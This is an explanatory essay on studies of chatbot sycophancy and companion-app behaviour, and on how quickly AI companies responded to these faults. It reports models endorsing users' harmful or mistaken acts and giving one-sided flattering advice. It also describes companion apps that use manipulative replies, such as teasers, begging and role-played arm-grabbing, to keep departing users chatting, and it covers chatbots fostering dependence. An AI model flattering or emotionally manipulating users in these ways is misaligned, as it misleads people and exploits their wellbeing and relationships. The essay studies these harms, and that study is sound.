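Research on what companion apps do to people could help adults decide whether to use one, but so far researchers have learned more about flattery than about attachment. Their results also bear on whether companies fix the faults that customers can see. For that to happen, customers have to notice a fault and mind it, and the experiments show that people can do one without the other. A person may notice a trick and keep using the app, or mistake flattery for fair advice.

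### Flattery that passes for fairness

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied a quiet kind of flattery, in which a chatbot tells people that they acted rightly. This is the study in Science that found 11 AI models endorsing users 49% more often than humans do. The researchers gave the models 11,587 prompts:

- 3,027 requests for advice on personal and social matters
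- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all of which other members had decided against the writer
- 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work

A language model then judged whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The 11 models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit disputes, on average, and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

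The 49% is probably a difference in percentage points. For the disputes, the researchers compared the models with a human rate of zero, and no rate can be 51% higher than zero in relative terms. The gap for the advice requests was 48%, and the average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49. If so, the models endorsed roughly 87% of the actions in ordinary requests for advice, while people endorsed 39%.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four Reddit disputes and read a single reply. In the third, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive replies that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour.

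Endorsement made participants more convinced they were in the right, by 43% and 62% in the two experiments with imagined disputes and 25% in the live chat. It also made them less willing to apologise or make amends, by 21% and 28% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the live chat. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

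Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. They often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". They had little reason to complain about flattery they had mistaken for impartial advice. Users in OpenAI's A/B test may have made a similar mistake when they rated HH.

The experiments suggest that changing a chatbot's tone or disclosing that it is an AI would do little to reduce the influence of its endorsement. Some participants read replies in a warm, human-like style and others read neutral, machine-like ones, with no clear difference in how endorsement changed their view of the dispute. A company could therefore remove the gushing tone that people mocked in April 2025 but leave the agreement, which matters more. The researchers also told some participants that a person had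 written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its endorsement swayed them just as much. New York's notices that a chatbot is not human would probably not protect anyone from this effect.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared endorsement only with disapproval. The chatbot's criticism may have made people more contrite than they would otherwise have been, which could explain some of the difference. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. Some participants in the live chats may also have been right about their quarrel, in which case greater conviction did them no harm. The researchers measured intentions right after the conversation and did not check later whether any friendships suffered.

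### Flattery mixed with useful advice

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a comparison with no chatbot. In March 2026 they gave each of 1,510 American adults 10 decisions from a set of 30. The decisions included how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to invest some money and how large a taxpayer's bill would be.

Participants first said which way they were leaning on each decision. They made some final choices right away and others after chatting for about three minutes, either with an ordinary chatbot or with one also instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. The order was random, and about half of the chats used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2.

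Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, and with the extra instruction this rose to 77%. The researchers wanted to know whether such one-sided advice pushed people further in the direction they already favoured. They divided participants into those leaning towards a higher number (more money sent, more invested) and those leaning towards a lower one, and calculated how much a chat changed the gap between the two groups:

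change in gap = effect on those leaning high − effect on those leaning low

A positive result would mean that the chatbot drove people apart. The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's choices normally vary:

ordinary chatbot: −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

more flattering chatbot: −0.012 − 0.021 = −0.033

The ordinary chatbot brought people closer together. For example, when deciding how to share money, generous people would give slightly less and stingy people slightly more. The more flattering chatbot had a very small negative effect, which could easily be due to chance. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected a sycophantic chatbot to drive people apart.

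The ordinary chatbot probably brought people closer together because it gave them useful information along with the flattery. On questions with a correct answer, it reduced their errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Someone who leans one way has probably overlooked a reason to lean the other, so even a one-sided adviser can help by mentioning it. The more flattering chatbot mentioned fewer such reasons, which may be why it did not bring people closer together.

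Participants liked the more flattering chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one, rating it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference may be due to chance. Overall, about 65% of participants wanted the same chatbot again, so a company would hardly notice such a small drop.

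The more flattering chatbot also made people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did. It seems to have improved their accuracy less, though this difference was not clear in every analysis. If the difference is real, these users could not easily have noticed the problem, because they felt surer while getting worse advice.

Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a chatbot that took their side to one that told them they were wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly preferred a mildly flattering chatbot to a more flattering one. Both results would make sense if people like validation up to a point, which existing chatbots may already have reached. The experiments also covered different topics, and people have less pride at stake in a tax estimate than in a quarrel with a friend.

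Neither team tested anything as flattering as HH at its worst. The best evidence that blatant flattery repels people is still the public reaction in April 2025, which was not an experiment and may have come from a vocal minority. The experiment with 30 decisions supports that conclusion only weakly.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. The researchers found no clear upward trend in this imbalance since 2024, which is some evidence against the fear that competition is making chatbots more flattering, but they found no decline either. By this measure, the ridicule in April 2025 did not make the industry's advice noticeably less one-sided, although it may have changed OpenAI's models more than others.

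Participants also liked GPT-5.2 better than GPT-4o. They found it more useful and more enjoyable, and were more than 5 percentage points more likely to choose it again. The #keep4o protesters would have disagreed, but they had spent months with GPT-4o and often wanted company from it, while the participants had a three-minute decision to make.

### How users catch a flatterer

Outside the laboratory, some people notice that a chatbot is flattering them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined how users found out, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between July and December 2025.

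The easiest clue was stock praise. Users grew suspicious when answer after answer began with "Perfect" or "Excellent", whatever they had asked. The other methods took more effort:

- Some users tested ChatGPT on things they already knew. One start-up founder suggested bad business ideas on purpose, and ChatGPT supported them.
- Some put the same question to Claude or Gemini, or checked the answer in a book.
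- Some asked a question in different ways and noticed that ChatGPT changed its answer to suit them.

These methods work best for people who already have doubts. Someone who asks for advice on a subject he does not know cannot check the answer against his own knowledge, and someone who is pleased with an answer has little reason to ask another chatbot. If a company removed the stock praise, users would lose the easiest clue that a chatbot is flattering them.

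Users' judgements can also be wrong. One user wrote that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May had become too agreeable. If the user meant April 2025, this is nearly the opposite of what happened, since both versions in use that month were sycophantic enough that Altman complained about them.

Sometimes people recognise flattery only later. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026), which uses the same Reddit posts, describes a user who had complained to ChatGPT about a colleague. The chatbot said that the user's feelings were completely justified and praised their bravery. The user later decided that they had read too much into the colleague's behaviour, and that acting on the advice would have turned an imaginary conflict into a real one. The live chats that Cheng and colleagues ran went much the same way, except that this user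 eventually had second thoughts.

The Reddit studies cannot show how many people fail to notice flattery, because the researchers searched for 73 words related to sycophancy and so mostly found people who had noticed it. They estimated that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern and 1.4% was about addiction, but these figures are rough because they come from counting words on lists.

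They also found that users who were isolated, or coping with trauma or mental health problems, often sought out agreeable replies for emotional support. These users may notice the behaviour but not regard it as a fault.

### What companions say when users leave

Companion apps have a habit that is easier to see than slow attachment. When a user says goodbye, many of them try to stop the user from going. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how often this happens and whether it works. (Julian De Freitas, a Harvard Business School researcher who also studied the grief of Replika users, should not be confused with Character.AI's co-founder Daniel de Freitas.)

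In records from three chatbots, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in long ones. The people who talk most therefore give an app the most chances to keep them from leaving.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the part of a user on six popular apps. After four exchanges it said goodbye, and two of the researchers judged the companion's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app:

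| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's main figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a mental wellness app, lowers the average to 31%. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a summary for an April 2026 talk, still put the share at over one-third.

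The audit does not show that companies wrote these replies on purpose. Users create many of the characters on Character.AI, and a model trained on romantic fiction may play a clinging lover without being told to. But Flourish had no such replies, so companies can probably avoid them.

To test whether the replies work, the researchers asked 1,161 adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six answers, and participants could leave or keep talking for up to 10 more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange with one of these answers and rated, out of 100, how much they would want to stop using the app.

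| Jessie's answer to a goodbye | Further messages sent | Extra seconds | Wish to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in role-play) | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user and begs them to stay | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

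Every manipulative answer kept people talking longer. The teaser had the largest effect, and participants who got it sent about 16 times as many messages as those who got the neutral farewell. (The figure in the study's summary is up to 14 times, but the averages it reports give nearly 16.) People stayed out of curiosity after the teaser, and some replied out of anger after the more forceful answers, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of conversations that continued, three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it.

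The teaser kept people longest. When researchers asked directly, participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it did not make them any keener to stop using the app. The begging and the grabbed arm kept people for less time and made many want to leave for good. A company that responded only to its customers would drop those two and keep the teaser. OpenAI nevertheless cut back on similar teasers in ChatGPT in March 2026, so companies do sometimes remove a tactic that most customers would tolerate.

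An extra minute and a half of conversation is not much of a harm, and these participants had only just met Jessie. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the teaser worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, but this is little evidence of how well it would work after five months. Begging someone to stay is creepy when a stranger does it, but may be touching or make the person feel guilty when it comes from a companion they love. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a review of research on companions, De Freitas (2026) predicts that such appeals will work better on attached users because they make people feel responsible for the companion as well as comforted by it. Nobody seems to have tested this yet.

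### Relief from loneliness

De Freitas also helped produce some of the best evidence that companions do people good. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), which he wrote with three colleagues, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. According to De Freitas, the other person was a stranger, and the companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did. People seemed to benefit mainly because they felt heard.

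The researchers also asked people to talk to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The conversations relieved loneliness throughout the week, but the benefit did not build up from day to day. Temporary relief is still valuable, especially to someone alone at night, and it gives people a good reason to come back every day.

Longer trials have produced mixed but fairly encouraging results. De Freitas describes a six-week trial in which college students who used a wellness companion became less lonely, felt better and felt more connected to their university than students who did not use it. The comparison group received no substitute, so some of the improvement may have come from the attention or from expecting to feel better. The app was also designed to improve well-being, so the result may not apply to an app that pressures users to stay.

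In another trial that he reviews, some people texted a chatbot every day and others texted a randomly chosen person of their own age group or situation. Texting a person reduced loneliness more. The comparison slightly favoured the human partners, who had briefly met the participants in person beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. But many lonely people have nobody to text, so for them the relevant comparison is often between a chatbot and no conversation at all.

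Some people report much larger benefits. In one study of Replika users, 3% said the app had helped keep them from suicide, though the researchers could not check what would have happened without it. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 18% said they used companions to practise social interactions, which might help them with other people.

Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, asked 24 adults who used chatbots for emotional support every week to keep diaries for two weeks, and then interviewed them. All 24 valued the convenience of a chatbot that answered at once, at hours when no friend was available. Most worried less about privacy or embarrassment than they would have with a person. Because the study recruited current weekly users, it would have missed most people who had tried using chatbots this way and given up.

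These benefits are closely tied to the risk. De Freitas lists constant availability, validation and freedom from judgement among the features that make people attach especially strongly to companion chatbots. Volpato and colleagues found that the chatbots' personal and positive language helped participants trust them, but also seemed to discourage participants from remembering they were talking to a machine. A company could remove manipulative goodbyes without making a companion less comforting, but making it much less available or less kind would also make it less helpful.

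### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

In 2025 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the best-known research on this question, a month-long trial with 981 people and a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users. People who used ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier. Volpato and colleagues report that trial participants who chatted longer than the researchers required also socialised less and became more dependent on the chatbot.

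The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation that people had, but let participants decide how much to chat beyond the minimum. Those who chose to chat a lot may have differed in many other ways from those who didn't, so the trial does not establish that heavy use made them lonely.

Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, or something else may cause both the loneliness and the chatting. For example, a participant whose closest friend moves abroad in the second week of the trial might become lonelier and start talking to ChatGPT for an hour every evening. He would end the month as a lonely heavy user, but the friend's departure would have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use. Measuring his loneliness at the start would not solve this problem, because the friend would not have left yet.

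To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign how much each person chats. They would also need a group without a chatbot to learn whether using one at all makes people lonelier, and De Freitas points out that the trial had none. The survey is even weaker evidence of cause because it cannot show whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so, and had also begun to confide in chatbots more and use them more for company. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship at least partly as companionship rose from 173 to 217.

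At the second survey, more intensive users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Both links were weak. In standard deviations, the first was −0.17 and the second about 0.14, and multiplying them gives the part of the difference in well-being that would run through lost company:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This would be about a third of a point on a scale like an IQ test's, where a standard deviation is 15 points. Taken at face value, the result means that the average user loses very little well-being in this way.

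Even this small effect may not be real. The researchers measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same second survey, so they cannot tell which changed first. A person who becomes ill may see fewer friends, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more. The 743 people who did not return may also have differed from those who did.

The average could still hide serious harm to a few people. At the 0.15% rate of heightened attachment that OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, a group of 439 would probably include one person with heightened attachment or none. The rate among Character.AI users may be much higher, but a survey of this size would still reveal little about the worst cases.

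People in the study who mainly wanted companionship at the start were no more likely than others to be using Character.AI a year later. Intensity of use was a much better predictor, and an increase of one standard deviation went with roughly double the odds of staying. If this holds more widely, wanting a companion does not in itself make someone keep using a chatbot, although the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

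The evidence that companion chatbots cause lasting dependence is weaker than the evidence that mild flattery pleases and sways people, partly because dependence is much harder to study. Researchers can show within eight messages that people like a chatbot that takes their side, but to find out whether companions cause people to lose friends, they have to follow a large group for a year or more and control how much each person chats. It is even harder for a user to judge the effect on her own life, because she cannot know how many friends she would have kept without the app.

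## Which differences explain the speed of the response

People who cannot tell how a companion chatbot is affecting their lives are unlikely to complain about it, so a company that waits for complaints may take a long time to act. Five product decisions provide a rough test of this explanation against its rivals.

| Decision | Who complained | Kind of pressure | Time to act | Cost of acting | Effect on attachment |
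|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws HH, April 2025 | Users and well-known people in AI | Customer | 3 days after the full release | A higher daily return rate | Probably little, since people had used HH for less than a week |
| OpenAI brings back GPT-4o, August 2025 | Users, many of them paying | Customer | About 1 day to promise it, 5 days to finish | Running an older model | Restored it for paying users |
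| OpenAI retires GPT-4o, February 2026 | Families who had sued (other users protested against the retirement) | Legal in the background, though OpenAI cited low use | 171 days after the Raines sued | Anger among the 0.1% of users who chose it each day | Reduced it by ending access in ChatGPT |
| Luka brings back erotic role-play for existing Replika users, March 2023 | Attached users | Customer | 7 weeks after removing it | Possible trouble with the Italian regulator | Restored it |
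| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors, autumn 2025 | Parents, lawyers and officials | Legal | 372 days from Garcia's lawsuit to the announcement | About a tenth of its users, but little revenue | Reduced it for known minors |

The three decisions that gave customers what they asked for, two of which restored attachment, took between a day and seven weeks. The two decisions that reduced attachment took more than five months and more than a year, and came while the companies faced lawsuits.

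But legal pressure can also be fast. Luka removed erotic role-play within days of the Italian order. Kuyda denied that the order was the cause, but if it hastened the change, a regulator got a faster response than Replika's customers did. The Garante could immediately stop Luka from processing Italian users' data and threaten a large fine, whereas a family that sues may wait years for a trial.

The gap between the response times for flattery and attachment also depends on the starting dates chosen. OpenAI's leaders received the first strange emails about ChatGPT's behaviour in March 2025, and the larger reduction in flattery came with GPT-5 in August, about five months later. For attachment, the count could start in 2024, when OpenAI let outside testers try a more human-sounding voice mode. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that some of them told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when the testing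 ended. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October 2025, at least ten months and possibly well over a year later. (Counting from the staff debate over Replika in 2020 would make it five years, but OpenAI had no chatbot of its own then.) Measured this way, the response to attachment still took longer, but the difference is much smaller than that between three days and several years.

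### Faults that buyers cannot judge

Economists sort products by how easily buyers can judge them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good, which people can inspect before they pay, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they can judge only after buying or drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase.

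Car repairs are a common example. If a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs, the owner still doesn't know whether the old part was fine. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) point out in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that customers still worry about unnecessary work after paying the bill.

The same chatbot can have some faults that users notice soon after trying it, as with bad wine, and others that are hard to judge even afterward, as with a doubtful car repair. HH's extravagant praise was the first kind. Quiet agreement and the long-term effects of a companion are closer to the second, since users may never learn whether they were harmed.

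### Using a product more than one wants

Some attached users know they have a problem and keep using the chatbot anyway. Richard, who had called Replika highly addictive, still fell into a depression when he lost his companion. Research on social media helps explain how someone can keep choosing a product while wishing to use it less.

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. They treat addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using a product today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and a self-control problem, in which the person plans to cut down but fails when the time comes.

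To measure habit formation, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group.

To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave some participants a tool that blocked an app once they reached a daily limit they had set in advance. Setting a limit was optional, but 89% did, and average use in the group fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which people without a self-control problem would have little reason to do.

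Allcott and colleagues used these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. This time was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

Character.AI's average active user spends two hours a day on the app. If the same 31% applied there, about 37 of those minutes would be more than the user wanted. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on a companion app, and the true share could be very different. The social media participants were adult volunteers, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits, so a limit hidden in a settings menu would probably have less effect.

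People can also overuse a product that does them more good than harm. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year for all American social media users, but cite estimates that a single platform can be worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to its users. Cutting down improved well-being only slightly. A lonely man may therefore be right to keep his companion chatbot even if he is also right to wish he used it less.

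The company may learn only that the user came back. He has not left or clicked thumbs-down, and may not ask for a limit. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay too little attention to how habits form.

### Who saw the fault and who complained

One explanation for a fast response is that users can easily complain about a fault they can see in a single answer. This fits the April rollback well. It also fits the return of GPT-4o and of Replika's erotic role-play, because customers could see at once that their chatbot's replies had become colder.

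But some visible faults lasted for months. OpenAI kept GG as the default until August, although users had complained about it before HH came out. After Garcia sued Character.AI, reporters kept finding predatory characters on the platform, in the kind of private conversation that often only a child sees. A quick fix may require that the people who see an obvious fault are also willing to complain about it.

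The difference that fits the table better is whether the people at risk complain about the product or defend it. Some of the people HH flattered joined in mocking it. People attached to GPT-4o defended it, and OpenAI gave in about as quickly as it had in April, but this time it restored a model that it knew could miss signs of emotional dependency. OpenAI's speed seems to have depended on how loudly customers objected, whether or not they were asking for something safer.

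To complain, people also need someone to blame. Noshin and colleagues found that many Reddit users who noticed ChatGPT's flattery thought OpenAI had designed it to keep them engaged and attract subscribers. Others blamed the training process or users. A woman who has drifted away from her friends over a year of nightly conversations with a companion chatbot may blame her job, her friends or her own shyness, and never think of complaining to the company that made it.

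A larger protest in February 2026 failed to save GPT-4o, so the size of a protest alone cannot explain OpenAI's response. The protesters had become less important commercially. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* attributes the August reversal to overwhelming requests from paying customers, but by February very few customers still chose the model.

OpenAI gave a gentler explanation for GPT-4o's return in its retirement notice, saying that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to a new model. That would make the return a long transition period. This may be partly true, but Altman had said in August that the model's future would depend on how much people used it.

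### Whether attachment was the product

Unlike OpenAI, Luka and Character.AI were selling a relationship with a chatbot. This difference may help explain why Character.AI took so long to act and then left adults' conversations unchanged.

A company's dependence on users' attachment probably affects how far it will go in responding to harm more than how quickly it will start. That dependence does not explain why OpenAI restored an attachment-forming model in about a day in August, since ChatGPT is a general assistant that most people use for things other than companionship. It also does not explain why Character.AI eventually took its main product away from minors.

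### What acting cost

OpenAI withdrew HH even though it had brought users back more often in the A/B test, so engagement was not the company's only concern. Concern about lost usage better explains why OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer in November 2025, a month after its managers set a target for daily users.

Character.AI complicates the explanation because it lost money on heavy use. Social media use fell by 16% in the limit experiment. If daily limits had reduced use of Character.AI by the same percentage, and computing costs and advertising income had fallen in proportion, the company would have saved about $1.1 million of its $7 million monthly computing bill and lost about $400,000 of its $2.5 million monthly advertising income. On these assumptions, helping people to cut down would have improved its finances.

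Investors may have given Character.AI a reason to keep minors on its platform. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reported in August 2025 that executives had discussed raising money at a valuation of more than $1 billion, when annualised revenue was about $30 million. With 20 million monthly users, that works out to about $50 of valuation and 12 cents of monthly revenue per user. If all users counted equally towards both figures, the 2 million known minors accounted for about $100 million of the valuation and $250,000 of monthly revenue. The company could therefore have been reluctant to remove them even if it lost money on them.

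Character.AI announced its ban about two months after those talks became public. Perhaps it had stopped expecting such a high valuation, or had concluded that lawsuits over children threatened it more than a smaller audience would.

### Having an old version ready

All three of the faster decisions restored something the company already had, whereas Character.AI had no safer version to go back to.

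Having an old version to restore made a quick response possible but did not guarantee one. Luka took seven weeks to offer the earlier Replika again. OpenAI could have switched off GPT-4o without building anything, but kept it for another six months.

Fast responses are more likely to restore attachment than to reduce it, because a company can usually bring back its previous product quickly, and attached users miss that product. Building a companion that comforts people without making them dependent would take new training and months of testing, and it may not be possible.

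### What the companies measured

OpenAI tracked how often people used ChatGPT long before it measured their attachment to it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track ChatGPT's hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use. Nick Turley recalled that the tracking was controversial because some colleagues did not see why it mattered whether people used the technology. OpenAI began its first study of ChatGPT's emotional effects in 2024, and in October 2025 it published its estimate of how many users showed heightened attachment.

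The lack of measurement helps to explain the slow response to attachment. A manager who sees the return rate every morning but has no figure for dependence will find it much easier to argue for a change that raises the return rate. Without measurements, people can also disagree about the size of the problem. Altman wrote that serious problems affected "a very small percentage" of mentally fragile users. Mental health professionals told the reporters that OpenAI might be understating the risk, and that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking, though most will never have a crisis with a chatbot.

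But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025 either, and it still acted in days because customers who used HH noticed the problem and reported it publicly. Users who are attached to a chatbot are unlikely to report their attachment, so a company that wants to know about it has to check for it.

Measuring a harm may also help a company fix it sooner. OpenAI's scores on its test of emotional reliance had improved greatly by October 2025, but the Raines had already sued the company by then, so the lawsuit may have contributed as much to the improvement as the measurements did.

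### How far five decisions can go

The explanations fit the cases better together than separately. Companies seem to act within days or weeks when customers complain in public, ignoring them would cost more than giving in, and another version is ready. In February 2026 the protesters no longer accounted for much of OpenAI's business, so it did not give in. At Character.AI few customers were asking for a ban on minors, and the company acted only after a year of lawsuits.

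This rule fits all five decisions, but that is weak evidence for it. Its three yes-or-no conditions allow eight combinations for only five decisions, and anyone writing such a rule already knows how those decisions turned out. OpenAI also made three of the five, so those three may partly reflect its managers' habits.

The selection of cases is also biased, because these decisions became famous when people got angry. If a companion app's developer noticed in the app's data that some users were withdrawing from their friends and quietly made its characters less clingy, outsiders might never hear of it. The selection therefore leaves out quiet fixes, which would count in the companies' favour, and faults that companies left alone without the public noticing, which would count against them.

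The harms also differed greatly in severity. Most people who laughed at HH's business advice had lost nothing, while the families who sued Character.AI alleged that its chatbots had contributed to suicide and self-harm. One might expect worse harm to bring a faster response, so the table may understate how serious the delay over attachment was. But a company facing a claim over a death has legal reasons to be careful about what it admits, which can slow its response.

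Several causes were often present at once. For example, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, few people still used it and families were suing, and there is no way to tell from the public record which mattered more.

### The case for the market

The April rollback is a good example of how markets police hard-to-measure qualities better than courts do. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analysed deals in which no outsider enforces the promises and the only penalty for breaking one is the end of the business relationship. They thought this assumption most realistic for qualities that are hard to measure, such as the taste of a hamburger. A chatbot's tone is also hard to measure. Many of HH's users knew within a day that it praised them too much, which a court might have taken years to decide.

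Professional customers have good reasons to demand honest answers. A programmer whose chatbot approves a bad design will find out when the software fails, and a business that builds on a model has to pay for the model's mistakes. Ordinary users may benefit from this demand if the company trains one model for everybody. Pressure from professional customers probably did not drive the April rollback, since OpenAI had not yet released HH to outside developers, but it gives AI companies a lasting reason to care about their reputation for accuracy.

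Competing chatbots also help, because someone who distrusts ChatGPT can put the same question to Claude or Gemini. Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend towards more one-sided answers in newer models, which is some evidence that competition isn't pushing companies towards ever more flattery.

The researchers also looked at when people want a chatbot's advice. Before each decision except the last, participants said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot than discuss a later one, and the researchers carried out one of these choices for 1% of participants. Participants tended to ask for help where they later found it useful and enjoyable. They did not favour the decisions on which the chatbot pushed people further towards their first leaning. Those who used AI at least weekly were also drawn away from their first leanings more than other participants. Regular users may differ from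 other people in many ways, but if experience with chatbots made people easier to flatter into extreme choices, one would expect the opposite result.

There may even be a market for protection against overuse. People would pay $4.20 for three weeks of social media limits. At that rate, a year of limits would cost about $73, slightly more than an annual Replika subscription did in 2024. If companion chatbot users would pay similar amounts for limits, a company could compete by offering them.

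*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, a 2025 study of AI advice, offers a further reason for optimism. It notes that markets for credence goods often work better than theory predicts, partly because experts are more honest than pure self-interest would make them. Many people at OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be good for its users, and some objected to HH before any customer did.

### The case against relying on it

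Customers can punish a company only for the faults they discover. Even after discovering one, customers who believe their companion exists in only one product may feel unable to leave.

Anderson and colleagues argue that even well-meaning companies have the wrong incentives. Retention targets and usage-based prices reward further conversation, including when the user would be better off talking less. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it drives engagement. The April rollback is a counterexample for flattery as blatant as HH's, but Cheng and colleagues' experiments concern a subtler kind that people rate highly and trust.

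Complaints can also conflict. Anderson and colleagues point out that users objected when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold. A company that followed each wave of complaints would keep adjusting the chatbot's warmth without learning which setting left people better off a year later.

One proposal is for AI providers to offer an optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. Users could choose whether the chatbot should carry out a task, think it through with them or challenge them. With their permission, the company would ask users days or weeks later whether they regretted a decision or had made progress towards a goal. It would also watch for warning signs such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance, and the chatbot might respond by slowing the conversation down or suggesting outside help.

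A company could sell such a mode, so the proposal is compatible with a market. But the people who most need it may not choose it, especially if they do not know they have a problem. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that follow-up questions could become intrusive and that a chatbot designed to improve people's lives could impose its makers' values on them.

Liability does not depend on users choosing protection. According to *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, it is the only institution that reliably sustains markets for credence goods, although real enforcement is imperfect. Enforcement against chatbot companies has been imperfect so far, since the Garcia case ended in a settlement and Character.AI's next owner may take over the app free of old claims. But unlike a complaint about a bad answer, a lawsuit does not require the user to have noticed the harm while it was happening,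 and a parent can sue on behalf of a child who loved the product.
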